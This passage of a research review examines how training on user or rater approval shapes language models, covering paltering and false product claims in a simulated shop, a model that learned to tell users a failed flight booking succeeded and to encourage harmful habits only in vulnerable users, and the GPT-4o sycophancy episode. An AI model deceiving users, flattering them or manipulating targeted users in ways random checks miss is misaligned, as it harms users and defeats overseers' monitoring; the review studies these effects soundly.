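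That paper also measured how well the customers did. A purchase that lacks what they need scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and the cheapest suitable product scores 1. As training went on, satisfaction rose but the average score fell below zero, so customers would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

To find out whether the assistant had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them, the researchers compared its claims with its answers to multiple-choice questions about the same features. Let p be the probability it gives there to the product having the feature, and let y be 1 if it tells the customer so and 0 if it says the opposite. Their Bullshit Index is

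1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between the two. The index is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly, and also if they reverse them perfectly, because a consistent liar still has to keep track of the truth. It is 1 if the claims bear no relation to the beliefs. After feedback training, the index rose by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly kept its knowledge but no longer reported it faithfully. If the multiple-choice answers are a fair measure of that knowledge, this is a case of competence that a model has but does not use.

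Besides outright false claims, four kinds of misleading language also increased in the shop. Paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, rose by 57.8%, unsupported claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8%, and vague qualifiers such as "many experts say" by 26.8%. On a separate set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, the increases were much smaller, between 7.9% and 9.9%, so the shop is an extreme case.

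Some of these kinds of language did more harm than others. With the other kinds held constant, paltering lowered the customer's score by 0.49 before the training and 0.89 after it. Unsupported claims lowered it by a little over half a point both times, while empty rhetoric had no clear effect on what customers bought. A plainly worded reply that mentions only a product's strengths can therefore do much more damage than one full of fine words.

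A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers in this training, so none of the feedback came from people. Another model labelled the misleading language. When people labelled samples for comparison, they agreed with one another only weakly. The model's labels matched the majority view 70 to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of people agreed. The false claims about features are firmer evidence than the four categories, because the researchers could check those claims against the table.

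### Lies about a booking

Companies can collect feedback from real users at little cost, usually as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model might learn from this feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In the later critique of Wen and colleagues, Carroll and others accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead. They question only the evidence for it in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

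The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO, a method that learns from single replies marked as good or bad, so it needs no comparisons between replies. They had the model talk with users simulated by other language models, trained it on the ratings, and repeated the process.

In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a flight, and the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted the problem, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In other conversations, it suggested the trip might not be a good idea or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened.

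In three other settings, the model learned to encourage harmful habits that users wanted support for, leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something dangerous, and endorse even extreme political opinions when users wanted agreement. It had already been through safety training and had rarely behaved this way before, but it changed within a few rounds of training. The researchers expect stronger training methods to make the problem worse, since it comes from the feedback rather than the method.

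Not every user would reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, so in a further experiment the researchers had only some users do this. Even when those users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations might see nothing wrong.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reliably reveal the problem either, since the manipulative models often scored no worse than before. Mixing safety examples into the training improved these scores but did little to change the behaviour. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

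The experiment shows what a model can learn if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do. Its vulnerable users had background descriptions written to suggest that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real people may give fewer clues and so be harder to single out. But the lie about the booking doesn't depend on users being vulnerable, because only the assistant can see the error during the conversation.

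### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on the 24th and started withdrawing it on the 28th. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had already blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback.

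Changing only the weights in a mixture of rewards can change which reply it favours. Suppose the plain reply to the man with toothache scores one point higher than the warm one on the main signal, but two points lower on users' ratings. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the plain reply leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If they make up 40%, the warm reply leads by 0.2 points. OpenAI's account doesn't give the actual weights.

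Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have caught the sycophancy, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings used in training.

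This episode is the best evidence that user feedback can help make a deployed chatbot display more support. It is weaker evidence that feedback was the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment, without comparing versions trained with and without the ratings. OpenAI also reported no accuracy figures, so the episode does not show whether users came to believe more wrong answers.

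### Users and annotators as judges

Shapira and colleagues expect user feedback to produce more sycophantic models than annotator feedback, because users are more likely to share the mistake that a reply endorses. User feedback is also likely to cause more trouble because users have a stake in the answer and usually rate a reply before they have acted on it.

A company has more control over annotators than over users. It can train them, give them time and reference material, pay them for accuracy and stop using those who do poor work. Wen and colleagues dropped ten of the 45 readers they first hired, mostly for low accuracy, and in particular excluded people who accepted the model's arguments without question. Users get no such training, and Williams and colleagues note that some may deliberately reward harmful behaviour.

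User feedback also comes from the person the model is talking to. If some users reward flattery and others punish it, the model can learn to treat them differently, as it did in the experiment with vulnerable users. Ratings from annotators who judge strangers' conversations give the model less information about which users are easy to please.

But users know better than annotators whether an answer helped them, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The experiments also don't cleanly separate user feedback from annotator feedback. The critics treat Wen and colleagues' work as a study of annotator feedback, but one of its reward models was trained on Chatbot Arena users' votes on answers to their own questions.

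The timing of feedback may matter more than who gives it. If an assistant lies about having booked a flight, the traveller finds out at the airport, but an annotator reading the conversation could not have known. By then, the training may already have counted the traveller's thumbs-up, unless the company asks for feedback again once the result is known.

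## Does training a model to sound warm make it less accurate?

Training on approval can change both a model's tone and its claims, so it is hard to tell whether one affects the other. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) changed only the tone of the training examples and then checked the accuracy of the models' claims. They suspected that training for warmth would reduce accuracy because people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, and models learn from text that people wrote.

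### Warmer wording, same facts

The researchers took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, balanced across factual questions, advice, code, creative writing, refusals and other requests. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies as if the user's closest friend had written them, and told it to keep every fact. They checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals. They then trained five finished models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the warm replies.

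An automatic measure showed that all five models came to sound warmer. It compares the probability that GPT-2, an early language model, assigns to a reply after words such as "My friend said" with the probability it assigns after "The stranger said". People who read the replies also rated them as warmer.

The test had 500 questions each on general facts, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on disinformation. The medical questions came from an exam, but the researchers reworded them to sound like a user asking about a brother or a wife. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers against a key. Its marks matched one human marker's 90% of the time and another's 86% of the time.

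Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general facts. In a regression that controls for differences between tasks and models, warmth training added 7.43 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues then added a personal remark to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rate between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.24 points. Saying that a lot depended on the answer barely changed it. In another version, the user stated a false belief, for instance by asking for the capital of France and suggesting London. Warm models had error rates 11 points higher than the originals on these questions, and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion.

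### Seven points, thirty points or thirty per cent

The paper's abstract gives a larger effect, with error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. The authors' preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), has the results for each model. The rise in errors, in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of question, was:

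| Model | Plain question | False belief | Sad user | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |

With all the other remarks included, there were 18 versions of the questions and 90 combinations of model and version. The rise reached 10 points in just over a third of these combinations, mostly for Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B, so the abstract's range describes the upper part of the results. On plain questions, only Mistral-Small reached that range. For GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, the gap was smaller with a sad user than on plain questions.

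The press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), presents the percentage-point changes as percentages. It describes warm chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate" and as making 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes, which are different quantities. If a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, a rise of 7.43 percentage points in its error rate gives it about 27 wrong answers, which is 37% more mistakes but only 9% fewer correct answers. Relative to each task's starting error rate, the average increase in the study was 60%, partly because the original models made few errors on disinformation, so even a small rise there was proportionally large.

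The release also reports that warm models were about 40% more likely to agree with false beliefs. This one is a relative increase. In the preprint, the share of wrong answers to users who stated a false belief rose from roughly 24% to 35%.

### Other explanations for the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, so Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the models on two standard tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). Four of the five warm models scored within three points of the originals on both. The smallest, Llama-8B, fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. Oddly, it was also the model whose accuracy on plain questions hardly changed.

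These scores suggest that a warm model may still have the knowledge but fail to use it in conversation. The tests with false beliefs support this more directly, because each model answered the same questions with and without the user's mistaken suggestion. The extra errors therefore come from questions that the model could answer correctly when nobody suggested a wrong answer. The case is weaker for the plain questions, because MMLU doesn't test the same facts, and a warm model could have lost some that MMLU doesn't cover.

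Warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Controlling for length reduced the effect of warmth training only slightly, from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

Refusals could have distorted the comparison too. The researchers left them out of the error rates, except on disinformation, where a refusal counted as correct. According to the preprint, the original Llama-70B refused 633 of 14,000 medical prompts and its warm version only 50. If the prompts the original refused were unusually hard, the warm version was scored on a harder set. But errors rose most in Qwen-32B and Mistral-Small, and both versions of each model refused no more than 1% of the medical prompts.

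The most informative control used the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. Three models trained on these replies did about as well as the original models or better, ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. According to the preprint, the cold replies were made by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual mistakes GPT-4o introduced when it added warmth should therefore mostly have remained, yet the cold models did not become less accurate.

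Still, an instruction to be concise and focus on information may make a model more accurate. The gap between warm and cold models could then arise partly because coldness improves accuracy. To rule this out, one would also need to train a model on the replies in their original tone.

Finally, instead of training the original models further, the researchers instructed them at the start of the conversation to be warm. The effects were smaller and less consistent than those of training. In the preprint, Qwen-32B lost 4 points of accuracy on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B gained 4 points on plain questions but lost almost 4 when a sad user stated a false belief.

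### Imitation is not feedback

The models in this experiment were made warmer by supervised fine-tuning, not by raters' feedback. The study therefore shows that these models could sound warmer while becoming less accurate, but not whether feedback training has the same effect. Raters often reward correct answers as well as pleasant ones, whereas the warm examples gave the models no reward for being right.

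The starting models had also been through their developers' feedback training, so the comparison doesn't show how warm or accurate they were before it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the trade-off. Warmth and honesty often conflict in people's conversations, and a model may learn from these that warm speakers avoid contradiction. Or raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness during the earlier feedback training, which would fit their preference for agreement. In either case, fine-tuning for warmth would strengthen an association the model already had.

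An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by giving the same warmth training to versions of one model from before and after its feedback training. If accuracy fell equally in both, the association probably came from the text.

If warmth training does reduce accuracy, feedback could do harm even when raters never prefer a wrong answer. Raters might reward a sympathetic tone in conversations where both replies are correct. The model would then become warmer everywhere, and might start to agree with a frightened man who is wrong about his painkillers. Blank and colleagues found a similar side effect in OLMo 3, which became more sycophantic after training on comparisons that hardly ever rewarded agreement.

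### A control with the tone left alone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, ran the missing comparison. They rebuilt the training set from the same source on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The percentages of correct answers were:

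| Model and test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, general facts | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1, misconceptions | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1, medicine | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen3, general facts | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| Qwen3, misconceptions | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen3, medicine | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, general facts | 49 | 35 | 44 |
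| DeepSeek-R1, misconceptions | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1, medicine | 68 | 58 | 59 |

Across these nine results, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the long, varied training conversations and the short factual questions in the tests. On this account, the training erases some of the models' earlier knowledge, whatever the tone of the examples.

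This is a serious objection to blaming warmth for errors on plain questions, at least in small models. But it doesn't explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models, trained on conversations from the same source, stayed accurate. Perhaps Shi and colleagues' longer training did damage that the shorter training did not. Newer models may also get worse by imitating the original replies, which came from an early ChatGPT.

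The two groups also measured accuracy differently. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test misconceptions and medicine, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-form answers because that is how people use chatbots. For general facts, Shi and colleagues required answers to match the answer key exactly, so a chatty reply could be marked wrong even when it was correct.

They also did not compare the two kinds of training on questions from sad users with false beliefs about facts, where warmth had seemed to do the most harm. Their own test of sycophancy used opinion questions about philosophy, politics and language research. All three models already sided with the user more than 90% of the time before any of this training, so warmth could not have raised that rate much.

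### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Reinforcement learning can also make a model more empathetic, and in one prominent experiment it did so with few apparent drawbacks. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in conversations with simulated users. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, played each user from a description that included a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After every reply from Qwen, DeepSeek-V3 predicted how the user would feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward was the final score divided by 100.

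On a benchmark that uses the same kind of simulated user, the best trained version raised its score from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with the user in a very bad mood fell from 76% to 9%. Other abilities changed little:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 26.7 | 28.0 |
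| Following instructions (IFEval) | 70.4 | 68.6 |

This version wrote out its reasoning before each reply. A version trained without that step reached only 61.7. Wang and colleagues report that models without the reasoning step tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you".

The researchers call these "verifiable emotion rewards", but the score is a language model's estimate of an invented person's feelings, and nothing checks whether a real person would feel better. The hidden intention gives the model something specific to work out, so the training may have improved its understanding of people as well as its manner. Some of the gains also carried over to everyday chat, where the score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, though a simulated user scored that test too.

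RLVER's mathematics and programming results are consistent with the warmth study, because Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also kept most of their scores in mathematics and general knowledge. Those models made errors when users asked factual questions in conversation, especially when the users also expressed a false belief. Mathematics and programming tests can't show whether Wang and colleagues' model would make the same errors.

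There is some reason to think that training a model to sound warm might make it less accurate. In training, the model was told to improve a friend's mood or grow closer to that friend, and its replies shifted from solving problems towards offering empathy. The simulated users also scored the replies before they could find out whether the advice was sound, as did the customers in Liang and colleagues' imaginary shop.

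Shi and colleagues came closer to testing this. They trained the same Qwen model with the method from *PERM* (2026), in which a judge model scores how well a reply shows understanding of the user's feelings, how warm it is and whether it meets the user's unspoken need. The model's mathematics score stayed at 87%, and its score for empathy in counselling rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. But its general factual accuracy fell from 35% to 29%, and its score for honesty under pressure fell from 26% to 20%. Its score on multiple-choice medical questions rose slightly, from 61% to 63%.

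The pattern is what one would expect if both earlier results were right, but it comes from a single training run. The honesty test has only 125 questions, so the drop in score amounts to seven or eight answers. The experiment also lacked a comparison run with a reward unrelated to empathy, the kind of control that Shi and colleagues had found missing from the warmth study.

The reward in that run included the judge's assessment of a reply's accuracy, but no check against known answers. *Echo-N1* (2025), another project on empathetic companions, combines a reward for empathy with one for sounding human and has none for accuracy.

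### Training for warmth and accuracy together

A reply can be both warm and accurate. The plain reply to the man with toothache would be just as accurate if it also sympathised with him. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

Shi and colleagues tried matching GPT-4o-mini's tone to the task. Telling the model to be warm at all times cut its accuracy on general facts from 73% to 62%. When they told it to save warmth for emotional subjects, its accuracy was 75%, but it was less empathetic in counselling than when they hadn't asked for warmth at all, apparently because it took the instruction's warning against unnecessary warmth too far.

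They also trained models on 4,803 examples from datasets that matched the tests. In one version of this data, every reply was warm. In the other, replies were direct about mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional about medicine and warm with people seeking support. Models trained on either version lost far less accuracy than those trained on general chat. Llama kept its scores on general facts, misconceptions and medicine even when all the replies it was trained on were warm.

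However, it had also gained much less warmth. Its empathy score in counselling rose from 3.47 to 3.61, compared with 4.28 after training on warm chat. The models may have stayed accurate partly because their manner changed so little. Uniform warmth also lowered scores for honesty under pressure in all three models. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%, but only to 42% when the tone varied. This suggests that uniform warmth itself reduced honesty, even when the examples matched the tests.

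The same study offers some evidence that matched training helps models answer distressed users. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions from ten of their tests. Before the extra training, these remarks lowered Llama's accuracy in medical reasoning from 43% to 29%, partly because the model sometimes directed people to crisis services without answering the question. After the matched warm training, they lowered it only from 53% to 49%. Warmth training therefore doesn't have to make a model worse at answering emotional messages if the examples include medical questions with correct answers.

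Safety may also depend on the training data. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) trained four models on conversations in which blunt, sceptical users received calm, warm replies. The models sounded warmer than before and resisted harmful requests better than models given ordinary warmth training, but their general knowledge scores fell slightly.

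Another approach changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. Researchers find a direction for a trait by averaging the activity for examples that show the trait and subtracting the average for examples that don't. Adding a multiple of this direction to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. If the directions for warmth and sycophancy overlap, reducing one trait will also reduce the other.

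Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found that warmth and sycophancy overlap in Llama 2 7B. Steering the model away from sycophancy lowered its sycophancy score from 85 to 46, but also lowered its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding warmth back in the usual way raised that score only to 30. The researchers then converted the model's internal activity to coordinates in which each trait has its own axis, so that changing one trait's coordinate doesn't change the other's. Steering in these coordinates brought warmth to 42 or 43, with sycophancy at 51.5.

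Their method recovered less than half of the lost warmth, and they think the two traits may be partly inseparable. But pushing the model towards warmth alone left sycophancy almost unchanged, at 84.5. Because the score was already so high, this result is weak evidence about whether warmth would make a less sycophantic model more likely to agree.

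## Do feedback-trained models check that they have understood the user?

If a user asks whether a painkiller is safe with his heart tablets but doesn't name them, a chatbot has to ask which ones he takes before it can answer. A rater who compares single replies sees the question but not the better answer it would have led to, so feedback training could discourage asking. But asking also makes a chatbot look attentive, and training could encourage it for that reason alone.

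### Common ground and grounding acts

People in a conversation rely on shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions, called common ground. They build it by asking, answering and acknowledging until they have enough evidence of mutual understanding to carry on. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) call these moves grounding acts, and study three of them in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*.

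A clarification question checks what the other person meant by something they said, as when a pharmacist asks, "By heart tablets, do you mean a blood thinner?" A follow-up question asks for more information, such as whether the pain has got worse since yesterday. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", signals that the listener has understood and is ready to go on. Putting "OK" in front of a question helps to tell clarifications from follow-ups. "OK, has the pain got worse?" sounds natural, so it is probably a follow-up, while "OK, do you mean a blood thinner?" sounds odd, which suggests a clarification.

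Any of these grounding acts can display understanding, but only a question can bring in new information. Users can also build common ground, deal with a possible misunderstanding or resolve an ambiguity, so *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) classifies their messages as well as the models'.

### Fewer checks than people make

Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. At each turn where the supporter, teacher or persuader had spoken, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message instead. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both sets of messages, and its labels matched the researchers' own fairly well. The percentages of messages with each act, for people and then for GPT-3.5, were:

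| Act | Emotional support | English lessons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9 → 10.8 | 12.0 → 11.6 | 8.2 → 1.7 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9 → 1.1 | 16.6 → 5.7 | 6.1 → 1.8 |
| Clarification | 3.1 → 0 | 3.8 → 0.6 | 0.3 → 0 |

Overall, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. The gap varied a good deal. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked almost as many follow-up questions as the teachers.

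The researchers counted a message as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else, so GPT-3.5's low rate doesn't mean that it seldom claimed to understand. In one of their examples, someone is sad because friends are upset about a job change. GPT-3.5 replied that it could understand why that would make the person feel down, but the reply didn't count as an acknowledgement because it also gave advice. At the same point in the conversation, the human supporter had asked whether the person was happy about the new job.

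The researchers also measured whether the model used grounding acts at the same points as people, with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Human supporters asked a follow-up question in about 28% of their messages. A model that asked at random at the same rate would match their choice to ask or not on 60% of turns, but its κ, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0. In emotional support, GPT-3.5's κ for follow-up questions was 0.12. People compared with one another reached only 0.36, so there is often no single right moment to ask, and a model that chooses differently from a human isn't necessarily wrong.

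### What preference training changed

To find out which part of training caused the gap, Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested versions saved during training on the emotional-support conversations. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, had no clear effect on κ. The second was DPO on UltraFeedback, the synthetic judgements that Murthy and colleagues also used. The longer DPO went on, the less the model's grounding acts coincided with people's. The correlations between training steps and κ were −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifications and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

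These correlations show that the decline was steady, but they don't measure its size. For follow-up questions, κ fell from 0.18 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.15 after DPO, and for acknowledgements it fell from 0.27 to 0.19. The researchers started DPO from the version with the highest κ. Some of that version's lead may have been luck, which would exaggerate the drop.

After preference training, acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19% of messages, above the human rate of 13%. Follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16%, further below the human rate of 28%. The model therefore signalled understanding more often but was less likely to ask questions that could help it understand. This would be expected if preference training rewarded appearing to understand, but the result comes from a single model, and the 95% confidence intervals before and after training overlap for both acts. Clarifications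 rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, but are too rare to compare.

The training data may explain the decline in follow-up questions. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the dispreferred ones. If this difference carries over to the reward, the amplification theorem predicts that questions will become rarer. However, the search counted every question mark, including those in offers of further help, and a model judged the replies, so these percentages don't show what human raters like.

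Training on human judgements seems to have a similar effect. Shaikh and colleagues tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on three collections of human feedback, including HH-RLHF. Grounding acts became 7.0% less common after PPO and 12.1% less common after DPO, and κ fell by about 40% with either method. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that people who judge one reply at a time reward what is immediately relevant and clear. They may see a question as a delay, even if it would have made the next reply much better.

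### Noticing an ambiguity without asking about it

Models often don't ask for clarification even when they can recognise that a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked the questions themselves, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

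Several things may exaggerate the large gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition was only a tendency to say yes. The task was to answer the question directly, which may have discouraged them from asking for clarification. The models were also old by the time of the study. The newest were from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generations.

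Su and Cardie suggest that training taught the models not to point out ambiguity, because raters prefer an answer. If so, the models would have an ability they don't use, like the knowledge that Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models kept. But Su and Cardie tested only finished models, so their results don't show whether the same models asked more questions before feedback training. The models asked even fewer questions when given relevant Wikipedia passages, although the passages did not make the user's meaning any clearer.

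### Guessing early and holding on to the guess

An early guess does more damage when the user supplies the facts a few at a time. To measure this, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split ordinary test questions into pieces in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. In one question, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must say when he will have 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, then revealed at most one fact per turn.

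Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that scores were on average 39% lower when the user gave the question in pieces over several turns than when the models got it all at once. Giving the models all the pieces together as a list lowered scores by only about 5%, so the rewording doesn't explain most of the drop. The models filled gaps with assumptions, proposed full solutions too soon, and then relied on those solutions even after the user had supplied the missing facts. In their best runs, scores fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. The two reasoning models did no better than the rest. They wrote longer replies, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

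Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss to misread intentions rather than missing ability. They split a model's chance of giving a particular reply into two parts:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation),

where the sum runs over everything the user might mean. If a model solves 90% of the tasks it has identified correctly, and identifies 72% of them correctly, it will get about 65% right, leaving aside lucky mistakes. This is close to the fall from 90% to 65% that Laban and colleagues report for average performance.

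Liu and colleagues see guessing early as a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies. They also object that Laban and colleagues' simulated users never corrected a wrong assumption. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, because their simulated users always stayed on topic and eventually supplied every necessary fact.

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap, because the user has left out information the model needs. That information is missing early in a conversation, but by the end of Laban and colleagues' tests, the model had all of it. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training five small models to wait for the information they needed before answering largely closed the gap, although the tests contained only about 100 problems per task.

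Newer models have improved unevenly. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models and found that spreading a task over several turns still lowered their accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points. In programming, though, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 stayed at or above 85% accuracy in every multi-turn version. None of these experiments compares a model before and after feedback training, so they provide only indirect support for Liu and colleagues' account of why models guess.

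### What current agents ask about

Wrong guesses do more harm when a model can act, for instance by spending a user's money or sending an email. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine recent models 74 tasks in a web browser. A language model played 44 invented users, who put the requests in their own words and sometimes left out requirements. On average, the models met 69% of the requirements when given the original instructions, but only 44% when given the users' versions.

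The agents could ask the user up to five questions but rarely did. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked questions in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions asked across all models, 24% sought a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated. Asking about something the user has just explained is probably a sign of inattention, even though it may look careful.

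Agents usually lost points because they tried to do something the user had asked for and got it wrong, so asking more questions would not have solved most of the problem. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a clarifying question did not recover the loss either.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from 20,160 runs of command-line and office tasks with some information removed. They estimated the effect of the agents' questions by substituting results from runs with full instructions. Clarification could have fixed much of the unfinished work but would not have prevented most violations of unstated restrictions. An agent will often get stuck and ask when it doesn't know what to produce, but it has no obvious reason to ask about a file that nobody has told it to leave alone. Asking also varied more with the harness, the software that manages an agent's tools and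 instructions, than with the model, so training is not the only thing that determines how often an agent checks.

### When a question works as a display

If a chatbot asks a sensible question and then uses the answer, people may conclude that it has also understood the rest of their request. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people, who each worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or buying earbuds. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before each reply, and the other half got the reply straight away.

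The researchers wrote the replies in advance with a language model and controlled their faults. Each had three paragraphs, one for each part of the decision. One of a participant's three replies met all the stated requirements, and each of the other two broke one. In a task about a smart lock, for example, the brief demanded installation within a week. The assistant asked whether the participant wanted to install the lock themselves. If they said yes, the faulty reply recommended a lock for self-installation that would take two weeks to arrive. Both groups saw the same kinds of faults, so the questions could make a reply fit people's preferences better but could not make it more correct. The results were:

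| Measure | Not asked | Asked | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Left the faulty paragraph as it was | 57% | 66% | 0.12 |
| Named the fault when requesting changes | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |

When judging whole replies, people who had answered questions accepted more of both the faulty and the correct ones. The difference in acceptance between correct and faulty replies was about the same in both groups, at 22 and 24 percentage points. The questions apparently made people more willing to accept any reply, without making them much worse at telling correct replies from faulty ones. People who had answered questions also seemed to leave more faulty paragraphs alone and report fewer faults, but those differences could be due to chance.

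Some of that readiness was justified. Requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% of cases to 11%, which suggests that the questions worked. But people also spent less time reading the replies, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81, and felt less need to double-check them. They rated the assistant's understanding of what mattered to them at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 in the other group, although their general trust in it did not differ significantly.

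People who had answered questions left the faulty paragraph alone 72% of the time when the assistant had asked about that part of the decision, and 59% of the time when it had not. They named the fault in 23% of cases when it had asked and 37% when it had not. Both differences were statistically significant. Someone who has just discussed how to install a lock may consider installation settled and not go back to check the deadline.

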